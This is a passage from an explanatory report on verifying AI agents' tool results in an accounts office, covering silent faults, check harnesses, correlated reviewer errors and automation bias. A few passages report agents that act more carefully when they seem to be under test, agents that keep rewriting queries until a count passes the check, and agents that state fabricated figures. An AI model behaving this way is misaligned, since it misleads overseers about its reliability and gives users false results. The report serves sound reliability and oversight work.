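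Rabanser and colleagues also injected faults, with a probability of 20%, and divided the success rate with faults by the rate without them. Most models scored close to the maximum, but the faults were failures of the tool service, the login or the tool call, which tend to be loud. Rewording the instructions revealed clearer differences between the models. An office with a limited testing budget should probably spend most of it on silent faults, since current models handle many loud ones well.

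*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey, warns that rankings of agents change with the sample of tasks, their mix of difficulty and the judge. The office's own invoices are therefore a better test than a public benchmark.

### Three calculations for the office

Suppose 20 of a day's 1,000 invoices are faulty, and a check has a 90% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate. It flags 18 of the 20 faulty invoices and 49 of the 980 correct ones. Only 18 of its 67 flags, or 27%, are real. In general, if q is the share of invoices that are faulty, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, then

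share of flags that are real = q × d ÷ (q × d + (1 − q) × f)

This problem is often hard to see in tests because they contain so many faults. If the tester runs 500 faulty invoices and 500 correct ones through the same check, 95% of the invoices it flags will be faulty. That share is higher only because faulty invoices are 25 times as common in the test as in real work. The tester should therefore take the detection and false-alarm rates from the test, but the share of faulty invoices from real work.

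When faults are rare, reducing false alarms helps the clerk far more than catching the last few errors. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% raises the share of real flags from 27% to 65%, while perfect detection would raise it only to 29%. Measured false alarm rates can be much higher than 5%. Dip and colleagues used a language model as a judge, and it flagged 82.4% of runs with a silent fault and 13.9% of clean runs. At those rates, about one in nine flags on the office's invoices would be real.

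The second calculation shows how high the miss rate could plausibly be after a perfect score. If a check misses a share m of faults, the chance that it catches all 300 planted faults is (1 − m)³⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when m is about 1%. This is the same 1% limit as for a sample of 300 invoices without an error. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of faults, so with only 30 planted faults and no misses, the miss rate could still be nearly 10%.

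This assumes that each fault is a separate piece of evidence. Three hundred copies of the Harlow error with different amounts are closer to one fault than to 300. Kraishan's 374 trials with silent errors reused the same 24 tasks. Allowing for that, the 95% range for the share treated as problems is 46% to 71%, compared with about 54% to 64% if the trials had been independent. By that measure, the 374 trials provided only about as much evidence as 57 independent ones. The office will learn more from adding new kinds of invoice than from rerunning the old ones.

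The third calculation estimates how many real errors nobody has found. It comes from ecology, where researchers mark the animals they catch and count how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Suppose two reviewers separately check the same batch of invoices. One finds 40 errors, the other finds 30, and 20 errors are on both lists. The second reviewer found 20 of the first reviewer's 40, or half. If that reviewer finds half of all errors, the 30 must be half of about 60:

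40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60

Together the reviewers found 50 different errors, so about ten remain undetected. With numbers this small, the total could reasonably be anywhere from 50 to 70.

The formula assumes that the second reviewer is no more likely to find an error the first reviewer found than any other error. In practice, reviewers tend to find the same easy errors and miss the same hard ones, which makes the estimate too low. Two copies of one model are especially likely to miss the same errors. If the batch contained another 40 errors that neither reviewer could see because the scanned invoices were cut off at the same place, the counts would be the same and the formula would still give 60. Ten is therefore better treated as a minimum.

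### What planted faults cannot show

A test covers only the faults that someone thought of and could plant. Zhang and colleagues list outdated values as a type of silent error but left them out of RITE because the agents had no way to tell that a value was old, though real supplier files contain many of them. Planted faults also don't measure how often each fault occurs in real work, and an attacker will look for faults that the tests left out. A test before launch can't show that the checks still work a month later, which is one reason to break monitors on purpose in the running system.

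An agent may also behave differently if it recognises the test. Zhu and colleagues ran ToolMaze with and without a warning that tools might fail. On silent faults that cleared on a retry, the warning raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate from 6% to 28%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 7% to 43%. An agent that realises it is being tested might become more careful in the same way, and the office would then overestimate how many faults it notices on an ordinary day. Kraishan's agents had a milder hint, an instruction to keep working towards the goal if a tool behaved unexpectedly.

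The tester can remove obvious giveaways, such as invented suppliers, round amounts and a batch in which every second invoice is wrong. The tests also need to be hidden from the people who check invoices, because a clerk who knows that test invoices arrive on Mondays will read more carefully that day. The tester can also compare the check's detection rate on planted faults with its rate on real errors that reviewers find later. If the check catches 90% of the planted faults but had flagged only 25 of the 50 real errors that the two reviewers found, the planted faults are too easy or too recognisable, and the office should use the lower rate to set its holds and caps.

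## Checking results before they are used

The number of errors a check catches depends largely on what it compares each result with. The table lists five kinds of check, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Kind of check | Example in the accounts office | A wrong result that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Format | The amount is a number and the supplier field isn't blank | £1,480 read from an invoice for £1,840 |
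| Plausible range | The amount is between £1 and £10,000 | The same £1,480 |
| Relation learned from clean data | The total is 1.2 times the amount before tax, as on past invoices | Harlow Paint in place of Harlow Print, because the sums still work |
| Exact invariant | Harlow Print's open orders plus everyone else's equal all open orders | A correct count of Harlow Paint's orders, when the agent should have asked about Harlow Print |
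| Independent source | The bank account matches the one the supplier confirmed by phone | An account that the supplier has since closed |

### Format and range

Format checks are easy to run, and they can be more useful on the request than on the result. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent slightly wrong requests to commercial data services from 27 vendors. The services interpreted some of these correctly anyway. Among the rest, all 111 requests for which the service's machine-readable description stated the allowed values or format produced an error. Of the 61 for which only a sentence for human readers stated them, 44 failed silently. In one people search, a company-size filter written "51,200" returned 28,417 people, while "51-200" returned 160,884, the same number as a search with no size filter.

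The remedy can be very simple. One service accepted 18 department names but gave only one of them as an example, and twelve models chose a name it didn't accept in all 88 attempts. Once the description listed the names, none of 89 attempts failed. The office can do the same for its own tools, but it depends on vendors for the rest, and only 15% of the parameters in 2,501 public service descriptions had any limit that a program could check. (Li and colleagues are affiliated with the company whose gateway carried the requests, and that gateway raised 110 of the 111 errors.)

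A valid request can still be wrong for the task. When the documentation for a car search service mentioned only "used or new", models looking for certified pre-owned cars chose "used" in all 23 attempts. The service returned real used cars in the right format, so only a comparison with the original task could reveal the problem.

A range check has to accept every legitimate value, so it also accepts many wrong ones. If real invoices run from £50 to £9,000, a £1,840 invoice misread as £1,100 passes, though the reading is about as far off as the wrong numbers Kraishan planted. A range narrow enough to flag it would also flag many correct invoices.

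### Relations learned from clean data

A program can also learn what normal results look like. The program in *Outcome Monitors* reads records of successful tool calls and turns the patterns that held in every record into rules. For example, a price is positive, the flight number in the answer matches the one in the request, or one field is a fixed multiple of another. Building the rules takes seconds and requires no calls to a model.

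On the harder tasks in the ToolMaze benchmark, these rules flagged 79.6% of silent faults and 1.4% of correct results. False alarms add up over a job with many tool calls, and 14 of 114 fault-free runs contained at least one. The rules flagged only about 46% of faults that were based on real incidents and written by an author who had not seen the rules. With one of the two models tested, the rules caught 25 of 30 errors in structured values, such as numbers and categories, but only 6 of 27 errors in plausible text. They missed every case of text cut short.

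A rule based on a few examples may hold only by chance. Dip and colleagues estimate the false alarm rate of a rule that held in n clean examples as 1 ÷ (n + 2), so a rule needs 98 clean examples to bring the rate down to 1%. Harlow Print sends one invoice a month, so collecting that many would take about eight years. The office would do better to learn rules from all its suppliers' invoices together where it can.

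### The count identity

Some wrong results break no pattern. *Testing Database Engines via Pivoted Query Synthesis* (2020) describes this problem in database software, where a bug may omit a row from an answer without causing a crash. Extra queries can expose such an error when their answers must together satisfy an exact invariant.

Dip and colleagues use one for counts. If N is the number of records that meet a condition, then for any two conditions A and B

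N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)

Suppose a catalogue holds 120 human samples, 30 of them blood. An agent requests the number of human blood samples, but the service ignores the blood filter and returns 120, a plausible number. The harness then requests the number of human samples that are not blood, and the service again ignores the filter and returns 120. The two counts should add up to the 120 human samples, but they add up to 240. A working service would have returned 30 and 90. The mismatch proves that something is wrong, but it doesn't show that the right answer is 30.

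When a request has three conditions, the harness repeats the test for each one, which takes two extra queries per condition. Testing only the last condition would miss an earlier filter that the service ignored. A simpler test replaces "blood" with "saliva" and checks whether the count changes. For services that publish a list of their parameters, the harness can also reject a request with an unknown filter name before sending it.

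Dip and colleagues found silent faults in 11 of the 15 public research databases they surveyed, where these checks would have been useful. Some services ignored misnamed filters or misspelt values, and six of the 14 that could be tested for it returned fewer records per page than requested, without warning. Swapping the filter's value exposed 26 of the 28 misnamed filters that services ignored. On the three services that ignored misspelt values, the count identity or the swap flagged all 15 misspellings and none of the 15 correct versions.

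However, the identity can hold even when the counts are wrong. Suppose the service treats "blood" as matching any label that starts with those letters, and so includes seven samples labelled "blood clot". It answers 37 and 83, which add up to 120, so the wrong count passes. The identity can also fail when the counts are correct. If ten samples have no tissue recorded, a database may leave them out of both groups, and the correct answers of 30 and 80 add up to only 110. The same can happen if the total changes between queries.

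The identity also tests only the query that the agent sent. Dip and colleagues replayed 60 wrong answers that their other checks had missed on real services, and found that the identity would have caught eight. In 38 cases it held because the agent had asked a different question from the task's, and the service's answers to that question were consistent.

### An independent source

Comparing a result with an independent source can catch an error even when it is consistent with everything else the service returns. *Testing Database Engines via Pivoted Query Synthesis* describes a 1998 proposal by a researcher named Slutz to run the same query on several database systems and compare the results. This works only if the systems are supposed to treat the query the same way. A disagreement doesn't show which source is right, so the office should hold the invoice until somebody finds out.

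Making sure that the source is independent is hard. In tests reported in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026), an agent received only half the rows of a sales file and reported revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. Recalculating the total from those rows would give $32,000 again. Checking a payment against the read step's record has the same flaw, so the office needs to check it against the invoice itself or details that the supplier confirmed separately.

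### What happened when the harness withheld bad results

Dip and colleagues built these ideas into a harness called SilentGuard, which tests every result before the agent can use it. If a result fails, the harness repeats the call once. If the new result also fails an exact check, the harness removes the number and reports to the agent that it could not be verified. From then on, the harness accepts only a count that has passed the check. After rejecting two other counts, it returns the answer that the count cannot be determined. If a result has failed only a learned rule, the harness leaves it visible and adds a warning, since the rule may be wrong.

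In the main test, agents had to count how many of 400 catalogue records met two or three conditions. The catalogue returned only a count, and the planted faults persisted on every call. Seven open-weight models gave a wrong count in 74.0% of faulty runs without protection and in 1.7% with SilentGuard. For three frontier models, all versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, the rate fell from 70.2% to 0.5%. The open-weight models got 84.9% of fault-free tasks right with or without SilentGuard.

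Almost all of this gain came from declining to answer rather than recovering the right count. In faulty runs, the share with no answer rose from 9.6% to 95.8%, while correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. One fault, which broke queries containing "not", probably caused most of the loss in correct answers. It often left the original count right but made the check fail.

The test also favoured the check, because the count identity can detect all six of the planted faults. Dip and colleagues wrote six more faults after settling the design, and ran the harness on them without a model. Wrong counts fell from 61.1% to 24.5%, but correct counts also fell, from 38.9% to 19.0%. The check did not fire in any of the cases that still gave wrong counts.

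Agents recovered when a check told them what to fix. On nine of the public databases, Dip and colleagues gave the agents documentation with one wrong filter name. SilentGuard cut wrong counts from 89.8% to 21.3% and raised correct ones from 3.5% to 69.5%. Rejecting unknown filter names did just as well on its own, probably because the rejection listed the allowed names. When the documentation instead gave the wrong date format for one service, a list of names did not help. SilentGuard still cut wrong answers from 97% to 20%, but only 3% of answers were correct.

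### Why warnings helped in one study and not in the other

In *Outcome Monitors*, the agent received the suspect result along with a warning that named the broken rule and listed other tools that could do the same job. When four models attempted 80 ToolMaze tasks with silent faults, the warnings raised completion from 10.9% to 28.1%.

The list of tools seems to have mattered most. In a separate test with two of the models, agents completed 29 of 114 tasks without warnings, 30 with warnings that left out the list, and 43 with warnings that included it. But these warnings came with every result, whether or not it was suspect, and the agents were given no other information about which tools were interchangeable. Some of the gain may have come from learning about the alternatives rather than learning that something was wrong.

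Dip and colleagues later found that warnings barely helped. Without any check, 74.0% of answers were wrong. A warning based on the count identity reduced this to 70.1%, and warnings based on learned rules, as in *Outcome Monitors*, reduced it to 72.2%.

The kinds of fault tested explain much of the difference. Many of ToolMaze's faults produce values that break a learned rule, and another tool can often supply the right value. A wrong count of 120, for example, breaks no such rule. In Dip and colleagues' tests, the learned rules fired in 3.5% of faulty runs and 6.2% of fault-free runs. Withholding everything the rules flagged still left 70.9% of answers wrong.

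The warnings based on the count identity did reach the agents, so poor detection can't be the whole explanation. The agents also seem to have noticed the warnings. In an earlier version of the test, their stated confidence fell from 1.00 on fault-free runs to 0.43 after a warning, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. But the agents had no good way to get the right count, and by default they gave a number anyway. When the warning also named recovery tools, wrong answers fell to 37.2%, but correct answers fell as well. Apparently the suggestions led agents to give up more often and didn't help them find the right count.

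The two studies also measure different things. *Outcome Monitors* scores completed tasks, so its main result doesn't show how many uncompleted tasks ended in a wrong answer rather than an honest stop. Completed tasks can also contain errors. In the test based on real incidents, wrong values reached a later tool call or the final answer in about a fifth of the runs where the researchers could trace them, and nearly two-thirds of the runs with these errors still passed.

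When Dip and colleagues ran the warnings from *Outcome Monitors* on ToolMaze with their own models, the agents completed 30.5% of the tasks that contained silent faults, compared with 23.2% when a prompt only told them to check results. The findings are therefore compatible. A warning can help if a rule detects the fault and the agent can get the value from another source.

### Warning, withholding or repairing

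The next table shows what the seven open-weight models did in faulty runs of the main SilentGuard test, depending on how the harness responded to a failed check.

| Response to a failed check | Wrong | Correct | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% | 16.4% | 9.6% |
| Warning | 70.1% | 14.1% | 15.9% |
| Warning that names recovery tools | 37.2% | 9.8% | 52.9% |
| Warning with permission to say "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 5.0% | 76.8% |
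| Withholding (SilentGuard) | 1.7% | 2.4% | 95.8% |
| Automatic repair | 3.0% | 57.3% | 39.7% |

Permission to decline made a big difference and takes one line in a prompt, so there is little reason to leave it out. But it isn't dependable by itself, because the share of wrong answers ranged from 0% to 59% depending on the model. Newer models weren't consistently dependable either. With a warning and permission to decline, GPT-5.6 Sol gave wrong counts in 2.3% of faulty runs and GPT-5.6 Luna in 45.1%.

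Withholding works better if the agent can't see the rejected number. When the harness accepted only verified counts but left the failed count visible to the agent, the open-weight models gave wrong answers in 8.8% of faulty runs and the GPT-5.6 models in 33.9%. The open-weight models often kept rewriting the query until some other count passed the check, and then reported that count.

A gentler option is to reject an answer but let the agent revise it. Kaynar and colleagues rejected final answers if their figures appeared in none of the tool outputs or disagreed with a recalculated total, and gave the agent one chance to correct them. Across four models, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and answers that stated wrong or unsupported values fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. A stronger model also advised the agents after errors, so the improvement can't be attributed to the checks alone. When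 a tool returned incomplete data, answers with wrong or unsupported values fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%.

Automatic repair looks best in the table because Dip and colleagues designed it for the faults tested there. The harness recalculated the count by another route and released it if that route passed its own check. In 216 cases covering the six new faults, the harness released 102 wrong counts and 79 correct ones with repair, compared with 53 wrong and 41 correct with withholding. It had marked 49 of the wrong repairs as verified, and nothing distinguished them from correct ones.

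The choice between repair and withholding depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If an unanswered case counts as zero, Dip and colleagues' results imply that, for the faults repair was built to handle, withholding is better once a wrong answer does about 44 times as much harm as a correct one does good. For the new faults, the threshold is only 0.8. Suppose a correct automatic result saves the office £3 of a clerk's time and a similar-name error costs £30, a ratio of ten. Repair is then better for known faults, and withholding for new ones. For a change of bank details that could cost £150,000, withholding is better in both cases. These thresholds come from counting tasks, so the office should recalculate them from its own planted faults.

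Repeating a call can also do damage, because it may repeat a booking, payment or message. In ToolMaze, a harness that sent every call twice averaged 2.36 such repeats per run. SilentGuard, which repeats only failed calls, averaged 0.24. The office should let its harness repeat lookups but never payments.

A system that withholds results also needs a way to handle them. At a fault rate of 25%, Dip and colleagues calculate that agents without a check would answer 90% of tasks, with 24.6% of those answers wrong. With SilentGuard they would answer 67%, with 3.3% wrong, and with automatic repair 80%, with 3.9% wrong, provided the faults are the kinds these methods were designed for. The office's fault rate is much lower. If its checks withheld all 20 faulty invoices a day, a clerk spending six minutes on each would need two hours. Learned rules with a 1.4% false alarm rate would add about 14 correct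 invoices to the clerk's daily work if the office checked one result per invoice, and more if it checked several. The extra time is probably worthwhile for payments, so the office could hold an invoice that breaks a learned rule instead of only attaching a warning.

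## Adding a second reviewer, machine or human

Automatic checks need something exact to compare a result with, and often there is nothing. For example, no rule can settle whether a smudged letterhead reads Harlow Print or Harlow Paint. The office may therefore want another model or a clerk to review a result before the pay step uses it. The value of this second reviewer depends mostly on how often the two reviewers miss the same errors.

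### The arithmetic of two reviewers

Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss the same error 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of the time. But some misses have a shared cause, such as a scan that neither reviewer can read. Reliability engineers often allow for this with the beta-factor model, which assumes that a share β of each reviewer's misses affects both reviewers at once and that the rest are independent. If each reviewer misses a share m of errors, the chance that both miss one is

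βm + ((1 − β)m)²

With β at 0.2, that is 0.02 + 0.0064, or about 2.6%. The table shows how many of the office's 400 faulty invoices a month get past every reviewer, assuming that a shared cause affects all the reviewers.

| Reviewers | Missed a month if misses are independent | Missed a month if a fifth share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| One | 40 | 40 |
| Two | 4 | 11 |
| Three | 0.4 | 8 |

The second reviewer is still well worth having. A third removes only two or three more errors a month, and adding more reviewers cannot bring the total below eight.

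A second reviewer's overall detection rate is therefore a poor guide to its value. In this example, it catches 90% of all errors but only 74% of those the first reviewer missed. The office can measure the lower rate by giving both reviewers the same planted errors. Out of 300, independent reviewers would both miss about three, while reviewers who share a fifth of their misses would both miss about eight.

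The rule for combining the reviewers' decisions also affects how many false alarms and missed errors there are. If either reviewer can hold an invoice and each has a 5% false alarm rate, together they hold about 96 correct invoices a day instead of 49, assuming their false alarms are independent. If the office holds an invoice only when both flag it, false alarms drop to two or three a day, but about 17% of errors get through, more than with one reviewer.

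### Twenty-seven programs with shared mistakes

Software engineers faced the same problem with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system runs every version and takes the majority answer. The expectation of very high reliability depends on the versions failing independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption.

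Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Once a program had passed 200 test cases, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and compared its results with those of a trusted version.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If failures were independent, the programs' individual failure rates would imply only about 126 such tests. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

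About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in theory but not with limited numerical precision. Others forgot one of the two angles at which three points form a straight line. Shared teaching can't fully explain these mistakes, because in the preliminary analysis every common fault appeared at both universities. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone.

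Avižienis, who had helped develop N-version programming, and several of his former students objected to the study. They argued that the problem was too small, the programming too casual and the testing too light, and that their own experiments had found few identical faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answer that those experiments never tested whether versions fail independently. They add that *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a NASA-led study of 20 programs whose team included one of the critics, also rejected independence.

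Another former student, Joseph, raised a better objection. Two programs can give different wrong answers to the same input, and a voter then won't choose either. Knight and Leveson reply that a system that produces no answer has still failed. That is true of a system that has to keep working, but some systems can stop safely. Their original paper describes a Swedish railway system that turns the signals red when its two programs disagree. The office can similarly hold an invoice for a few days, so even two wrong readings are useful if they differ.

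The dispute continued in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, where Cai, Lyu and Vouk still called fault correlation a debatable topic. Lyu had been one of the critics. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence at the reliability life-critical software requires, because failures that rare would take too long to observe.

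Voting can still help when programs don't fail independently. Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence did not hold for their problem. By their figures, a single program failed on about 700 tests in a million on average, while a group of three failed on about 40.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students. Using five harnesses, 23 models wrote 69 programs in three languages, and 48 of the programs passed the entry tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests in a million, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of these joint failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Majority voting among three programs cut average failures from 387 to 131. About two-thirds of the possible groups of three never failed, but a group with two perfect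 programs can't fail, whatever the third does.

### How often language models err together

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly. Among 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On a second set of questions with more options, pairs from a group of 349 models did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Random choice is a low baseline, since some wrong answers are more plausible than others. But in both sets, models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. An office that buys its second model from another vendor may therefore gain less independence than it expects, especially if both models are accurate.

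Similarity also affects how one model judges another. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked nine models to mark other models' written answers as right or wrong without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B approved 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). The finding is a correlation, and the models are now old, but results from 2026 also show large overlaps in errors.

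Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent judges a panel is really worth. If k judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, the effective number is

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ)

A panel of nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, adding more models without limit would raise the figure only to 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the panel did worse than its best member.

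Some of these errors are debatable, because the answer key was the majority view of 100 people, who disagreed on many of the questions. Invoices usually have a definite answer. Still, if two reviewers each miss 10% of errors (m) and their misses have a correlation of 0.39 (φ), the share of errors that gets past both is m² + φm(1 − m), or about 4.5%. In the office that is 18 errors a month, compared with 11 when a fifth of the misses share a cause.

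Varying the models in other ways doesn't eliminate the errors they share. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), shared errors persisted despite changes of model family, prompt style or training seed, and ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered a legal question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but voting often discarded it.

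Investigating disagreements is therefore more useful than settling them by vote. In Kohli's main test of 1,000 questions, all nine judges gave the same answer on 319, and 29 of those answers were wrong. A person who correctly settled every disagreement would have left only those 29 errors, compared with 282 for the best judge, but would have had to read the other 681 questions. Two models reading ordinary invoices should disagree far less often, so the office could realistically have a clerk check every disagreement.

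### A model reviewing its own work

A model that reviews its own answers is an extreme case of two similar reviewers. In one analysis, Kim and colleagues used a judge model's own answers as the answer key, so a wrong answer counted as correct if the judge had given the same one. A model that graded itself this way would always score 100%.

A model can give different answers to the same question, so a second check sometimes helps. It is most likely to catch a slip, which is an error the model makes only occasionally, such as reading £1,840 as £1,480. It is much less likely to catch a misconception, which is an error the model makes nearly every time, such as reading a Harlow Print letterhead as Harlow Paint. The read step would make the same mistake when checking its answer, and so approve it.

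Simply asking for more care brought little or no lasting benefit in tests by Sinha and colleagues and by Kraishan. A review has more evidence to check the work against if it includes new information, such as a recalculated total, the result of running the code or the original document.

A reviewer that can change answers may introduce errors into correct ones, as needless repairs did in the earlier calculation. The office can avoid most of this damage by letting the reviewer put a record on hold but not overwrite it.

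### A million steps without an error

When a model's errors are slips, repeated attempts can make it extremely reliable. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) showed this by using a system called MAKER to solve the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves.

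MAKER uses a new model call for each move. The call receives a strategy, the current position of the discs and the previous move, and returns the next move and the new position. The system keeps requesting answers until one is k votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p and always makes the same mistake when it is wrong (the worst case), the chance that the right answer wins is

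1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)ᵏ)

If each answer has a probability p of 99.9% of being correct, taking one answer per move would almost certainly produce an error somewhere. Requiring a lead of two votes gives about a 35% chance of completing every move correctly, and requiring a lead of three gives a 99.9% chance. Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small model, with a lead of three, and it completed the puzzle without an error.

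The formula also shows that voting works only if the right answer is more likely than any single wrong one. Suppose the read step misreads a particular Harlow Print letterhead as Harlow Paint in 60% of attempts. Voting until one answer leads by three then selects the wrong name about 77% of the time, and requiring a longer lead makes this worse.

For voting to work, separate attempts also have to fail on different steps. When the researchers ran the model twice on 10,000 sample moves, it never got the same move wrong both times. But a few moves in the full puzzle were much harder, and one took 18 rounds of voting. To reduce shared errors, the system discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since long answers were often confused. This lowered the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

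MAKER also had advantages that office work often lacks. The researchers supplied the strategy and divided the task into tiny steps, each with one exact answer that the system could compare between votes. Each call received all the information it needed to find that answer. If a scan has cut off the supplier's name, reading it more times won't recover the name.

Majority voting helped only slightly in Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, perhaps because every vote was based on the same history of earlier mistakes. Each call in MAKER receives only the current position and one previous move. The office could limit context in a similar way by reading each invoice in several new sessions, then send a clerk any invoice on which the readings differ.

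### Why people miss errors in automated work

A clerk can be a useful second reviewer because people and models often make mistakes for different reasons. But people are prone to automation bias, so a clerk who sees the AI's answer first may miss an error they would have caught alone. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two forms of this bias. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the automated system did not flag it.

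Carelessness explains only part of people's over-reliance on automation. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review of aviation, medicine and the military by Parasuraman and Manzey, which traced over-reliance to how people divide their attention. A clerk with other work to do will naturally spend less time checking something that is nearly always right.

Human review is harder when errors are rare. Suppose the automatic checks leave two faulty invoices a day among about 1,000. A clerk who approved everything without reading it would be right 99.8% of the time, and the approval log would look almost the same as a careful reviewer's. Attention also tends to fade during long stretches without errors, and those stretches get longer as the read step improves.

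Automation can also deprive reviewers of the practice they need. A clerk who enters invoices by hand learns which suppliers have similar names and which often change their bank details. Someone who has only clicked "approve" may not know that Harlow Print and Harlow Paint are different firms. The office then relies on that person for the unusual cases that the software could not handle.

### What happened when physicians checked AI answers

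Medicine provides some of the best evidence on how people use AI advice that is sometimes wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions, first alone. They then saw an AI system's answer with its sources, rated whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own answer.

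The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw the AI's answers. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. No group reconsidered the questions without the AI, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about them a second time.

In 48 cases, the physician's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that no source supported the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the seemingly supported answers may have come from harder questions. Even so, a plausible source seems able to make a reviewer abandon a correct answer. In the office, an invoice linked to a real Harlow Paint order might have the same effect on a clerk.

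Physicians missed more correct answers by trusting the AI too little than by trusting it too much. In 171 cases the physician was initially wrong and the AI was right, and in 61 of those the physician's final answer was still wrong. Wrong AI advice led physicians to abandon a right answer in 17 cases. The AI alone would probably have done better than the physicians did with its help, since it was right on about 88% of the 192 questions for which the paper gives enough detail to calculate its accuracy.

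Pathologists benefited less in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a sample, and the study recorded whether AI advice moved their estimate across a 25% threshold. In 560 assessments with AI support, the advice led them to correct 29 wrong judgements and abandon 38 right ones. The study reports the 38 abandoned judgements as an automation bias rate of about 7%, but that rate is calculated over all the assessments, including those in which the advice was right, so the rate among cases with wrong advice must be higher. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate.

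Randomised trials give a more favourable picture of people working with AI, at least compared with people working alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three of them. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning. In their 2025 trial on managing patients' care, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion before or after theirs. But neither of the later trials showed a clear advantage for physicians with AI over the AI alone.

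These results support using AI to help a person decide, but they are weaker evidence for using a person to catch an AI's rare mistakes. The AI in Chanda and colleagues' study was wrong on roughly one question in eight, and each physician answered only 16 questions. An office clerk might see one wrong invoice in 500, so the trials are probably a poor guide to how alert that clerk would be.

### Making the second reviewer more independent

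Giving reviewers different information is the most reliable way to make them differ. The clerk, like the automatic checks, should therefore work from the original invoice as well as the read step's record.

It also helps if the second reviewer uses a different method. A second language model may confuse the same two similar names on a letterhead, but a program that looks up the supplier's tax number doesn't rely on the name. The two checks aren't fully independent, because something still has to read the number off the page, but a misread number is unlikely to match another supplier's.

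The office should also consider what the reviewer sees on screen. According to the research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task from scratch. A reviewer can check the supplier name against a picture of the letterhead in a second, while a paragraph on why the model chose Harlow Paint takes longer to check and mostly makes the choice sound reasonable.

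The clerk could also decide before seeing the AI's answer, which also reduces over-reliance. The clerk types the supplier and amount from the invoice, and the harness compares them with the read step's record. At a minute each, checking 1,000 invoices a day would take almost 17 hours, so the office could use this check only for large payments, new bank details and a random sample. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study also answered first, but they still abandoned some right answers after seeing the AI's. When the two readings differ, the harness should therefore save the clerk's original answer and send the invoice to someone who has seen neither reading.

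Planting errors can give the clerk something to find during long stretches in which nothing else is wrong, and it shows the office how many errors get past. Suppose the office mixes ten faulty invoices into each day's work, and the clerk misses 30 of the 200 planted in a month. The miss rate is 15%, with a plausible range of about 11% to 21%. A rise over the following months might mean that the clerk has too many invoices to read or has started to trust the read step too much. The harness must keep a list of the planted invoices where the clerk can't see it, and block all of them before the pay step, even those the clerk approves.

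## Testing for misuse and attack

A fraudster will look for the kinds of error that the office didn't think to plant in its tests. Unlike a fault, an attacker can also repeat whatever works, hide it, and target several safeguards at once, so a detection rate for ordinary errors may not apply to an attack.

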